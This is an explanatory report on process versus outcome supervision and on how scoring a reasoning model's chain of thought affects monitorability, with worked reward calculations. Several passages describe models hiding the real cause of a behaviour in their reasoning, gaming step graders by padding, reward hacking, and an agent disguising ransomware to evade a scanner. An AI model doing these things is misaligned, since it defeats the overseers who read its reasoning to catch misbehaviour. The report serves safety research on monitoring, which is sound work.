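# When scoring a model's chain of thought turns it into an output

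## What are process supervision, outcome supervision and a graded chain of thought?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The chain of thought can run from a few lines to many thousands of words, mostly in ordinary language. Models do better on hard problems when they write one, and people can read it to find out how a model came to do what it did. Developers train these models by scoring the text they produce, and the score can depend on the answer alone or on the chain of thought as well. Some researchers once recommended scoring the chain of thought, and many now advise against it. Their disagreement is easy to misread because its central term, "process supervision", has been used for more than one method.

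### From tokens to transcripts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the completion reaches a fixed length or the model emits a token that marks the end. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses π(a|s) for the probability of the token a after the text s. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

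The model generates its reasoning and its answer as one stream of tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a template that tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The tags help whoever reads or scores the text afterwards. During generation, the reasoning is just earlier text, and each token of the answer can depend on it as well as on the prompt. The prompt, the chain of thought and the answer together make up a transcript.

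Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities. The model writes several attempts at the same prompt, each attempt receives a score, which is the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more probable and low-scoring ones less. DeepSeek's developers sampled 16 outputs for each question and compared every output with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

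Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i, its "advantage", determines whether training makes that attempt more or less likely, and how strongly. Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts at a mathematics question are right and get a reward of 1, while the other four get 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

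Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of the whole attempt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to predict the next token of example texts, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes complete responses. Rewarding a right answer therefore also makes the reasoning before it more probable, even if nobody has looked at that reasoning. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* describes such training in two ways, treating either each token as an action, with the main reward arriving at the end, or the whole completion as a single action. In the second description, the chain of thought and the answer are parts of the same action.

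### A sample transcript

Take a short word problem. Mara buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 6 pencils to each of 2 friends. How many pencils does she have left? A model writes:

1. Three boxes of 12 pencils make 36 pencils.
2. Two friends get 6 pencils each, so Mara gives away 12.
3. 36 − 12 = 24.

It then gives its answer, 24.

If the second step instead said "Each friend gets 12 pencils, so Mara gives away 12," the final answer would still be right, because step 3 would still use the number 12. But the statement about the friends would be false, and the conclusion would not follow from it, since two friends with 12 pencils each would take 24. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution to a problem about face masks that states "there are 2 days in a day" and still reaches the correct total. The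 paper therefore reports final-answer errors separately from trace errors, where the answer is right but at least one step is wrong.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision is training feedback that depends on the final result. For the pencil problem, a program compares the model's last number with 24, and both versions of the transcript pass. Process supervision is feedback on how the model reaches the result. A checker who reads each step would pass the first version and fail the second at step 2.

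Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did this at scale. They hired people to mark each step of a model's mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were, for example, subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. They used the marks to train a second model, a reward model, to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. If it gave the three steps of the faulty pencil transcript 0.99, 0.10 and 0.90, the score would be about 0.09.

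Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They specify that "process supervision" in their paper refers to the feedback the reward model received. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the method more loosely, as directly training a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. That would require a further step, in which the reward model's scores are used to train the model that writes the solutions.

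Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, use the two terms more broadly in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise systems end to end on final results. At the other, developers build systems from sub-tasks people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps.

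One of Stuhlmüller and Byun's examples is a neural network that advises on business decisions. In the outcome-based version, developers train the network to decide on trades, product launches and hiring, and they reward it according to business returns or some other long-term measure, so it learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight. In the process-based version, it learns to imitate actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly. In an intermediate version, the network imitates actions that people chose in advance, but developers use predicted long-term metrics to choose between actions that look about equally good. They expected most systems in practice to fall somewhere between the two extremes.

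### Two senses of "process"

The adviser example fits the definition only loosely, because one term is being used for two ideas. The definition is about supervising reasoning steps, but the supervisor in the example judges actions, and no one needs to read the network's reasoning.

Process supervision can mean two things. The first is scoring the written steps of a solution, as the labellers of mathematical solutions did. The second is approving or rejecting an action based on how good it looks beforehand, regardless of its later effects. If the adviser proposes opening a shop in another town and the supervisor approves, the proposal earns its reward whether or not the shop makes money.

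Uesato and colleagues explain in a footnote that the contrast between outcome and process applies to any sequence of actions. They refer to reasoning steps only because those are the only actions their word problems allow. This makes it easy to confuse process supervision with grading a chain of thought, but a model that can send emails or run code also takes actions that are separate from the reasoning it writes.

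A method can count as process supervision in the sense of approval even if no one reads the chain of thought. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, reconstructs a proposal by the writer Holden Karnofsky in which an AI system thinks for a while in isolation and then proposes a step, such as sending a certain email. People sometimes audit the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts only what the system did since its previous step. The system might have brainstormed for five hours in a way no human could follow, but on Karnofsky's definition this would still be process-based supervision, as long as the system had no contact with the outside world during those hours.

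In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a version of this idea into a training method for language models. In the discussion below a post on the method by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, a reader asked whether it amounted to using only process-based feedback. The reply added a second requirement, that training must not pass later rewards back to earlier steps, and called this a "semi-orthogonal axis". A developer can score every step of a solution and still let the reward for step 3 strengthen whatever the model wrote in step 1, so knowing that the steps are scored is not enough to tell which behaviour the scores will reinforce.

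### Graders, monitors and graded reasoning

A grader is a person, program or model whose score enters the training reward. A chain of thought is graded if changing its wording alone can change that reward. Formally, if R(x, c, y) is the reward for prompt x, chain of thought c and answer y, the chain of thought is graded when R(x, c, y) ≠ R(x, c′, y) for some pair of texts c and c′. A step-by-step grader gives the two pencil transcripts different rewards, so the reasoning is graded. A program that checks only whether the answer is 24 gives them equal rewards, so the reasoning is ungraded, although it may well change in training along with the answers.

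DeepSeek-R1 was trained with some rewards that graded the chain of thought and one that did not. For helpfulness, the reward model scored only the final summary, because the developers wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. For safety, it scored the entire response, including the chain of thought. After an earlier model mixed English and Chinese, the developers also added a language reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This reward did not depend on whether the reasoning steps were sound, so a graded chain of thought does not imply process supervision.

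A monitor also reads transcripts, but its verdict does not affect the reward. It might alert an engineer, block an action or fill in a report. The same model can be a grader or a monitor, depending on how its verdict is used. DeepSeek's safety reward model was a grader during training, but it would have been a monitor if the company had run it on the same transcripts only to count the unsafe ones. Some papers use these terms differently. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model rewrites loan applications and loses reward if it mentions the applicant's nationality. They call the component that imposes the penalty a monitor, but this report would call it a grader.

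The distinction matters because training pushes the model to score better on whatever enters the reward. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that developers train to make money by operating a computer, and which discovers that it can do so by emailing ransomware. A basic scanner on outgoing code would probably catch it. But if the developers make the same scanner's alarms part of the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. In practice the boundary is somewhat blurry, because a developer who redesigns the training tasks after reading a monitor's reports also lets those reports influence the model, though far more coarsely than a reward on every transcript would.

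Three more terms describe the reasoning text itself. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect some property of the model's behaviour. Suppose the pencil problem comes with a file that contains the answer key, and the model copies 24 from it. If the chain of thought mentions the key, a reader can detect the copying. Reasoning has become obfuscated when the text no longer reveals what drives a behaviour that persists, as when the model, after further training, still copies the answer but writes out the three arithmetic steps instead of mentioning the key. Reasoning is load-bearing when the model needs the text to reach its answer. A capable model hardly needs to write anything down to take 12 from 36, but in a long calculation it may depend on intermediate results that exist only in the text. Uesato and colleagues cautioned early on that written steps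 need not represent a model's internal reasoning.

### The question

Byrnes's first reaction to process-based supervision was that each step a model prints is itself the outcome of a computation nobody sees, so calling the supervision of printouts "process-based" is "almost a shell game". The objection applies especially to a graded chain of thought, which is both a record of how the model worked and a text that training rewards it for writing. Does scoring visible reasoning still supervise how a model reaches its answers, or is it outcome supervision on a second output? And how has scoring changed the reasoning when developers and researchers have tried it?

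## Why was grading the reasoning first recommended, and why do many now advise against it?

The advice to grade reasoning came from research on mathematics, where a language model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wanted the steps to be correct too, and they expected that rewarding good steps would also help make more capable systems safe. But by 2025, many safety researchers valued the chain of thought for the clues it gives about what a model is doing, and they feared that scoring the text would remove those clues.

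### Right answers, wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared ways of giving feedback to a language model with 70 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the most outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program kept those that ended in the right number, and the researchers trained the model on them. They ran five rounds and kept the best model. In the most process-based version, the model learned to imitate complete human-written solutions from the dataset. Imitation required people to write hundreds of tokens per question, compared with one to four for a bare answer.

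The researchers also trained two reward models that score solutions step by step. They trained one on labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right, and the other on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, if there was one. They could use either reward model to pick the best of 96 finished solutions or to select the text on which the main model trained next.

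The table gives the main results, with trace error as a share of the correctly answered problems.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
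| Imitation of human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have nearly equal final-answer errors but very different trace errors, because feedback on the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Suppose 60 of 96 attempts at the pencil problem end in 24, and six of those 60 contain the false sentence about each friend getting 12 pencils. Training on right answers uses all 60 as good examples, so the false sentence becomes more likely along with the rest of the text in those attempts. Imitation instead gives the model a person's steps to copy.

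The trace error rates are noisy because the raters often disagreed. The 3.4% would be 0.0% if a step counted as wrong only when both raters marked it, and 6.8% if one rater's mark was enough. The small differences at the bottom of the table therefore mean little. The large gap between answer-only training and imitation is more credible, since it appears both with and without a reward model.

Uesato and colleagues reported improving on the best earlier results, from 16.8% to 12.7% in final-answer error and from 14.0% to 3.4% in trace error. The two earlier figures come from different systems. A single model achieved both new figures after training on human solutions and then with the *outcome-trained* reward model, so the drop to 3.4% does not measure the benefit of human step labels.

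Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on outcomes also greatly improved the reasoning steps. Its verdicts agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a model can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer to check it. Reinforcement learning on this reward model therefore graded the chain of thought, even though nobody had labelled steps for it. They warned that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

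### A label for every step

Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two kinds of feedback when judged only by final answers. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI did find a difference, using harder problems, a stronger model and about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" mostly showed its labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model must have missed at least one error in each. The training labels stopped at the first mistake, so step labels carry the same information as an outcome label when a solution is correct, and also locate the error when it is not. The location is useful on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error and learning only that an attempt failed adds little.

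The step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The outcome-trained one did only slightly better than a majority vote. But the two had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small reward models on identical solutions, varying only the labels, which the large step-trained reward model supplied in place of humans. The small models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. On questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics exams, the large step-trained reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained one 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

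Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between their result and DeepMind's to scale. In their data, too, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage of step labels grew as they collected more of them.

### The safety case for scoring steps

Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision is safer because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", whereas an outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour, and a model may learn to exploit the proxy. They expected it to make reasoning more interpretable too, because the model would follow a process that people endorse. Safer methods often reduce performance, which researchers call an alignment tax. In this case, process supervision solved more problems than outcome supervision, so they described the tax as negative, but they noted that nobody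 knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

The experiment supports the claim about performance much better than the claim about safety. The labellers judged whether each step was correct and reasonable as mathematics, and the model that wrote the solutions never trained on the resulting scores. A line of algebra also gives a model little to conceal. The data therefore could not show whether reasoning would stay informative if a model were trained on scores for it and graders disliked some of what it revealed.

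Uesato and colleagues had made a different argument, about tampering, in which a system corrupts the source of its own feedback. An assistant optimised for total user satisfaction might nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action as it comes, a later change in their preferences cannot raise the reward for the action that caused it. This argument is about approving actions, not scoring reasoning text.

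Another developer, Anthropic, made the broadest case for process-oriented learning in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. It likens outcome-oriented learning to trial and error, and process-oriented learning to practice with an expert coach, where success in any one round may hardly matter. Anthropic expected human experts to keep understanding the individual steps AI systems follow, because the systems would have to justify those steps to people. Training would not reward success achieved in "inscrutable or pernicious ways", and people or their proxies could penalize each attempt to deceive or acquire resources. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. It also wanted to learn where the method fails and what happens when developers mix it with outcome-based training.

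Anthropic's argument covers both senses of process supervision. A supervisor can penalise a system for seizing resources because that is an action. The prediction about human understanding also depends on the assumption that the steps a system presents for approval are the steps that produce its behaviour.

### The chain of thought as evidence

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) sets out the newer view. Its authors came from the UK AI Security Institute, several research organisations and the leading AI developers. They included Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the earlier DeepMind study, and Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the earlier OpenAI one. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who also co-wrote the OpenAI study, endorsed the position paper.

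Korbak and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model's final answer and shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to that answer. They compare the text to activations, the internal numerical states of a neural network, which nobody scores either. The text may therefore contain things that would lose reward in an output, such as an intent to misbehave. For example, a model following a malicious instruction on a website may write that it is transferring money because of that instruction, and a monitor can catch that sentence before the transfer goes through.

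They give two reasons to expect such sentences. The first is that some tasks require written reasoning. Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which information flows through a fixed number of layers for each token. A hard enough task requires more dependent steps than those layers can carry out, so the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language. The second reason is that models often write out their thinking even when they don't need to, though a monitor can rely less on this tendency. Neither reason guarantees that the incriminating part of a plan will appear in the text.

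In the comments on the forum post announcing the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a sceptic objected that training pushes the chain of thought only to be useful for the final answer, not to be faithful. One of the paper's authors replied that nothing pushes it to have good grammar either, yet by default it mostly does. The comparison shows that a property can survive without being rewarded, but faithfulness might not.

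Korbak and colleagues describe the opportunity as fragile, and they list direct supervision as one of the threats. If developers score a chain of thought for being short, keeping to a style, avoiding offensive content or using valid reasoning steps, the text might reflect less faithfully how the model reaches its decisions. The mathematics labellers had been scoring the last of these. Korbak and colleagues also warn that much more outcome-based training could cause the text to drift away from readable language, and that new architectures might let models reason without writing anything down.

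Korbak and colleagues don't call for a ban on scoring either. They consider it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of process supervision could greatly improve how models behave, and they say it might also help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. If the gain were large and the loss of monitorability small, a developer might reasonably accept the trade. They advise developers to measure monitorability and weigh it in decisions about training and deployment.

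Developers have taken up that advice to some extent. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discuss these considerations in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* calls on researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability for as long as possible.

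One commenter in the *Chain of Thought Monitorability* discussion objected more strongly. The commenter imagined a company that runs a classifier for bad thoughts over the chain of thought and penalises whatever it flags. Bad behaviour in deployment would fall, so the company would face commercial and public pressure to continue, but the commenter thought that "this way leads to disaster in the long run". On this view, the early success is part of the danger because it removes the company's reason to stop.

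### Did safety researchers reverse their position?

Another commenter in the same discussion thought safety researchers had reversed their position. This person wrote that the consensus a couple of years earlier had been to favor process-based over outcome-based reinforcement learning, because the process-based kind encourages a model to choose actions for reasons that people endorse. The commenter quoted Anthropic's statement and the DeepMind and OpenAI papers in support.

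The commenter then suggested why the view had become less popular. Outcome-based training seemed to work better, so recommending the alternative made little sense. Outcome-based training had also not yet produced the opaque reasoning that its critics feared. It did lead to plenty of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, but the hacking was fairly easy to see in the chain of thought as long as nobody optimised against it. The commenter expected little from a new rule against optimising the chain of thought, since developers would drop that too once following it put them at a disadvantage.

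A reply, apparently by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a senior author of the position paper, disputed this history. The writer describes the MONA experiments as his own work, and the next commenter agrees with "Rohin". Shah recalled that many people at OpenAI had explicitly wanted to avoid process-based reinforcement learning for safety reasons, so as not to put pressure on the chain of thought. At Google DeepMind he could think of perhaps five to ten people, out of thousands, who favoured it on safety grounds. He did not know what had happened at Anthropic but would have been surprised if the idea was central there. In his view the field had never drawn a line against outcome-based training, except in a trivial sense. The next commenter recalled that some safety researchers had tried to hold a line but most had not, and that the earlier idea had never been as widely accepted as monitorability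 now was.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Recommendations published by three organisations show that the case for process supervision was prominent, but not how many colleagues agreed with it. Shah's recollections are evidence of how many agreed, though they are one person's memory of informal conversations. If he is right about OpenAI, the company published its best-known argument for rewarding the chain of thought while many of its staff opposed doing so.

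Shah also wrote that he was still keen on process-based reinforcement learning, especially for long tasks whose results are hard to judge, and he cited MONA as the most direct experiment on the safety idea behind it. This is consistent with his support for the position paper. The apparent reversal comes partly from using the same name for both approving actions and scoring reasoning.

### Better solutions or better evidence

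Training methods changed between 2022 and 2025. In the GSM8K experiments, the model's answer was the entire worked solution, with the number on the last line. The model wrote no separate draft, so anyone supervising the explanation was also supervising the reasoning. The developer of a reasoning model can instead reward a clear explanation in the response and leave the chain of thought alone.

Step graders are still in use. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes one for systems that look up documents while they reason. It checks the logic of each step and whether the retrieved passages support it. Engineers also object to step graders for reasons that don't depend on using the chain of thought to monitor a model. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model that trains directly on the scores of a learned step grader can exploit the grader's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning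 with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the related point that learned step graders make it possible again to game the reward, which developers had prevented by checking final answers with a program.

The larger change was in how people wanted to use the text. Uesato and colleagues cared about trace errors partly because a pupil needs correct steps as well as a correct answer. For teaching, replacing a bad step with a good one only helps. But a safety researcher who reads the text as evidence needs the bad step to stay if the model relied on it. Suppose again that the model copied 24 from an answer key. Three clean lines of arithmetic would be more useful to the pupil, but the safety researcher needs the sentence that mentions the key. A grader that looks for valid mathematics would reward the arithmetic and might well mark that sentence down.

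The early findings on mathematics still hold despite the change of purpose, and Korbak and colleagues do not dispute that feedback on steps can reduce mistakes in them. They question the further hope, clearest in Anthropic's statement, that people who reward the steps will still understand how the system works. That hope depends on whether a reward can improve the written steps without weakening their connection to the computation that produces the answer.

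## Is a reward on the reasoning text different in kind from a reward on the answer?

Training can improve a model's written steps only by raising a number, the reward. When a developer scores both the answer and the reasoning, the two scores are added together. In most language-model training, the behaviour that earns the highest total is the same whether the developer rewards the reasoning step by step or all at once at the end. In this respect, a reward on reasoning text is no different in kind from a reward on an answer. But step rewards differ from one another, since some only divide the answer's reward among the steps, while others add a new objective.

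### One sum with two terms

The reward for a transcript can be written as

R(x, c, y) = R_answer(x, y) + λ · R_text(x, c)

Again, x, c and y are the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. The weight λ sets how much the text counts, and at λ = 0 the chain of thought is ungraded. In the usual notation, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), R_answer is 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 if not. R_text is a sum of step scores, each depending on the prompt and the reasoning up to that step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on almost exactly this formula in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. Their reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus a weighted sum of scores from a reward model trained on individual steps, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

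A language model's final state includes the steps that led to it, so R_text scores part of the final state, as R_answer does, even though it looks like a score for the steps alone. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action and all the text so far as the state. The last state is therefore the finished transcript, and every earlier state is a prefix of it.

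A finished transcript contains every step of the reasoning, so a scorer can cut it off after each step, score the text up to that point, and recover every step score. R_text(x, c) is therefore a function of the final state, just as R_answer(x, y) is. Many other problems lack this property. A chess position, for example, does not record the moves that led to it, so the play can't be scored move by move from the final board alone.

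### 2.9 either way

Suppose λ = 1 and the grader scores the correct pencil transcript, which has three steps and the answer 24. It gives the first two steps 0.9 and 0.8 but the third only 0.2, because "36 − 12 = 24" is an equation with no explanation. The right answer adds 1.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at each step | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.9 |
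| Pay at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A version that explains the subtraction in words might get 0.9 for its third step and 3.6 in total. It beats the bare version by 0.7 on either schedule. The gap between any two transcripts is also the same on both schedules, and so is the gap between averages. The model with the highest average total is therefore the same whether the developer gives the reward at each step or at the end. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves the general result that two decision problems have the same optimal policies if they differ only in how they spread the same total reward over a sequence. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means its probabilities for the next token.

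The penalty for drifting from a reference copy does not change this. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the policy that does best once the penalty is included:

π*(τ) ∝ π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ) / β)

Here τ is a whole transcript, π_ref is the reference copy, r(τ) is the total reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Step rewards affect the result only through their total. With β = 1, a total reward that is 0.7 higher for the worded version multiplies its odds against the bare one by e^0.7, or about 2, under both schedules.

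The argument requires the total reward to be a plain sum. If each reward counted only 0.9 times as much as the one before, the step-by-step schedule would be worth about 2.51 and the lump sum about 2.11, so a model could gain by earning its points early. Rafailov and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically uses no such discount. The argument also doesn't cover methods that reinforce each step only for its own score, without adding later scores.

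### What the schedule does change

A reinforcement learning algorithm has to assign credit for a transcript's reward to parts of the transcript. A common approach adjusts each step's probability in proportion to the total reward from that step onwards. If the developer gives a reward at each step, the third step of the bare transcript gets credit for 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, the second for 2.0 and the first for 2.9. If the developer gives the whole reward at the end, all three get credit for 2.9.

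The lump sum thus credits the third step with 1.7 points that the model had already earned before writing it. On average this does no harm. Let K be the points the model has earned by the time it reaches state s. Their average contribution to the adjustment at s is

K · Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = K · ∇Σ_a π(a|s) = K · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1 however training changes them. The two schedules therefore push the model in the same average direction, but the lump sum usually does so with more noise, and a noisier signal takes more samples to follow.

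How a reward is spread over the steps doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can determine whether a model ever finds that behaviour. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that for one standard family of learning methods, the number of updates needed to correct the bias from a delayed reward grows exponentially with the length of the delay. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards alone in a broad class of problems. They also construct a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d features, where any learner that sees only the total needs a number of attempts exponential in d, while a learner that sees each step's reward needs roughly d².

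Jia and colleagues distinguish outcome from process supervision by when the feedback arrives. They count feedback as outcome supervision if it comes only after the final output, even if it is based on the "overall quality of the model's chain-of-thought". Lightman and colleagues had run into the same ambiguity. In their comparison of labels, one set of outcome labels came from checking final answers, and another came from a large reward model trained to judge individual steps, which they used to label each solution as a whole. The second set worked noticeably better. The researchers said it was not clear which set was the more appropriate baseline for outcome supervision, but they preferred the second.

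In the pencil example, the 1.9 points for the text could be such a verdict. On this usage, they are outcome supervision if the grader gives them all at the end, and process supervision if the grader gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 along the way. In both cases, training pushes the model toward the same transcripts.

### Instalments on the answer

Sometimes a developer wants nothing but right answers and uses step rewards only to speed up learning. This is safe if the step rewards cancel out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to ensure that. The method, called potential-based reward shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and pays the learner for changes in it:

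F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state after s and γ is the discount factor, equal to 1 in a plain sum. When the payments are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) derives what remains. If G is the original total over T steps, the new total is

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The starting state is the prompt, so Φ(s_0) is the same for every attempt. If the final potential Φ(s_T) is zero, shaping shifts every attempt's total reward by the same amount, so the ranking of attempts does not change.

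For the pencil problem, suppose the potential is the model's chance of going on to answer 24. This chance is 0.75 at the prompt and 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99 after the three steps, and the final potential is set to zero. The steps then get rewards of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.04, and the right answer gets 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The total is 0.25, which is the original reward of 1 minus the starting potential of 0.75. Every transcript that ends in 24 gets this same total, and any that ends in another number gets −0.75.

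Rewording the reasoning moves points from one step to another but can't change the total. A model that copied 24 from an answer key would get 0.25 whether or not it mentioned the key. So this reasoning is ungraded, even though every step receives a score.

Step rewards that do not cancel can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a reward of −1, and a move towards the goal adds 3. Going forward and back then gives a total of +1, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If moving back also subtracts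 3, as it would with a potential, the round trip totals −2, the same as without shaping. According to the 1999 paper's abstract, adding rewards not derived from a potential may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the problem.

The condition on the final potential is crucial for text. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses potentials that depend on the whole history, requires the final one to be zero. On a road, all routes end at the same goal, so the final potential affects every route equally. But each transcript is its own final state, so the final potential can differ between transcripts. Suppose the potential is the running total of the text scores in the first pencil example, which goes from 0 to 0.9, 1.7 and 1.9. Its changes are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, which are the same scores the grader gave.

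Any set of step scores can be written this way, as changes in a potential. If the developer subtracts the 1.9 when the transcript ends, the grader's scores for the text don't affect which transcripts are best. Otherwise, the 1.9 stays in the model's reward as R_text.

Advantages are another way to spread the answer's reward across steps. DeepSeek's advantage compared whole attempts, but a single step can also have an advantage, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. Jia and colleagues prove that a developer can use the advantages of any policy as step rewards without changing which policy is best. In text, these advantages add up to the answer's reward minus the starting chance, as in the pencil example. Rewarding each step with the chance of success itself, known as the Q-value, can change which policy is best. Jia and colleagues construct a problem, with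 total rewards between 0 and 1, where the policy that earns the most Q-value gets a reward at least 1/3 lower than the best policy's.

The pencil problem shows one way this could happen. A line that repeats step 2 leaves the chance of success at 0.95, so its advantage is zero, but it would receive another 0.95 if the developer used Q-values as rewards.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded a reasoning step for its advantage, meaning how much it raises the chance of success. They disagreed with the common view that a step reward should mainly judge whether the step is correct or relevant, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to discover the right answer. If they measured advantages with the model being trained, the update would be the same as with the answer reward alone, since standard algorithms already compute that model's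 advantages.

They therefore measured progress with a different model, the prover. A very strong prover is useless because it can solve the problem from any point, so no step changes its chance of success. A prover somewhat weaker than the model in training can work well. Compared with outcome rewards alone, their method needed five to six times fewer samples and improved accuracy by more than 6%. Its update credits each step with only its own progress under the prover, so the cancelling sum does not strictly apply. Still, a step can score well only by making a right answer more likely, not through its style or candour.

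### A second thing to aim at

The grader who gave 0.2 for a bare equation and 0.9 for the same equation in words was expressing a preference about text. Both versions end in 24, but their total rewards are 2.9 and 3.6. No later reward cancels the difference, so training now pushes the model toward the worded version, and the model has a second target besides the answer.

Gao and colleagues showed how far that target can lie from the first when they trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on competition mathematics. With the step scores added, the model ended up less accurate than when it was trained on right answers alone. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the reward model scored at 0.98 and 0.97. It then kept adding steps, some of them just single words or emoji, until the total came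 to 146.42, in a scheme where a right answer contributes 1. The formula placed no limit on the text score, so the optimisation was working correctly when it trained the model to keep adding steps.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies, and both stabilised training. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can never add to the total. The second, Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps and drops the reward for the last step. Most of the sum then cancels, as it does in potential-based shaping. The reward that remains still depends on a judgement of the text, but the model can't multiply it by writing more.

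The two terms can also conflict without any padding. Suppose one transcript gets three step scores of 0.9 and reaches a wrong answer, while another gets three of 0.5 and reaches the right one. With λ = 1, the transcript with the wrong answer gets the higher total reward, 2.7 to 2.5. The developer would need to set λ below about 0.83 for the transcript with the right answer to score higher.

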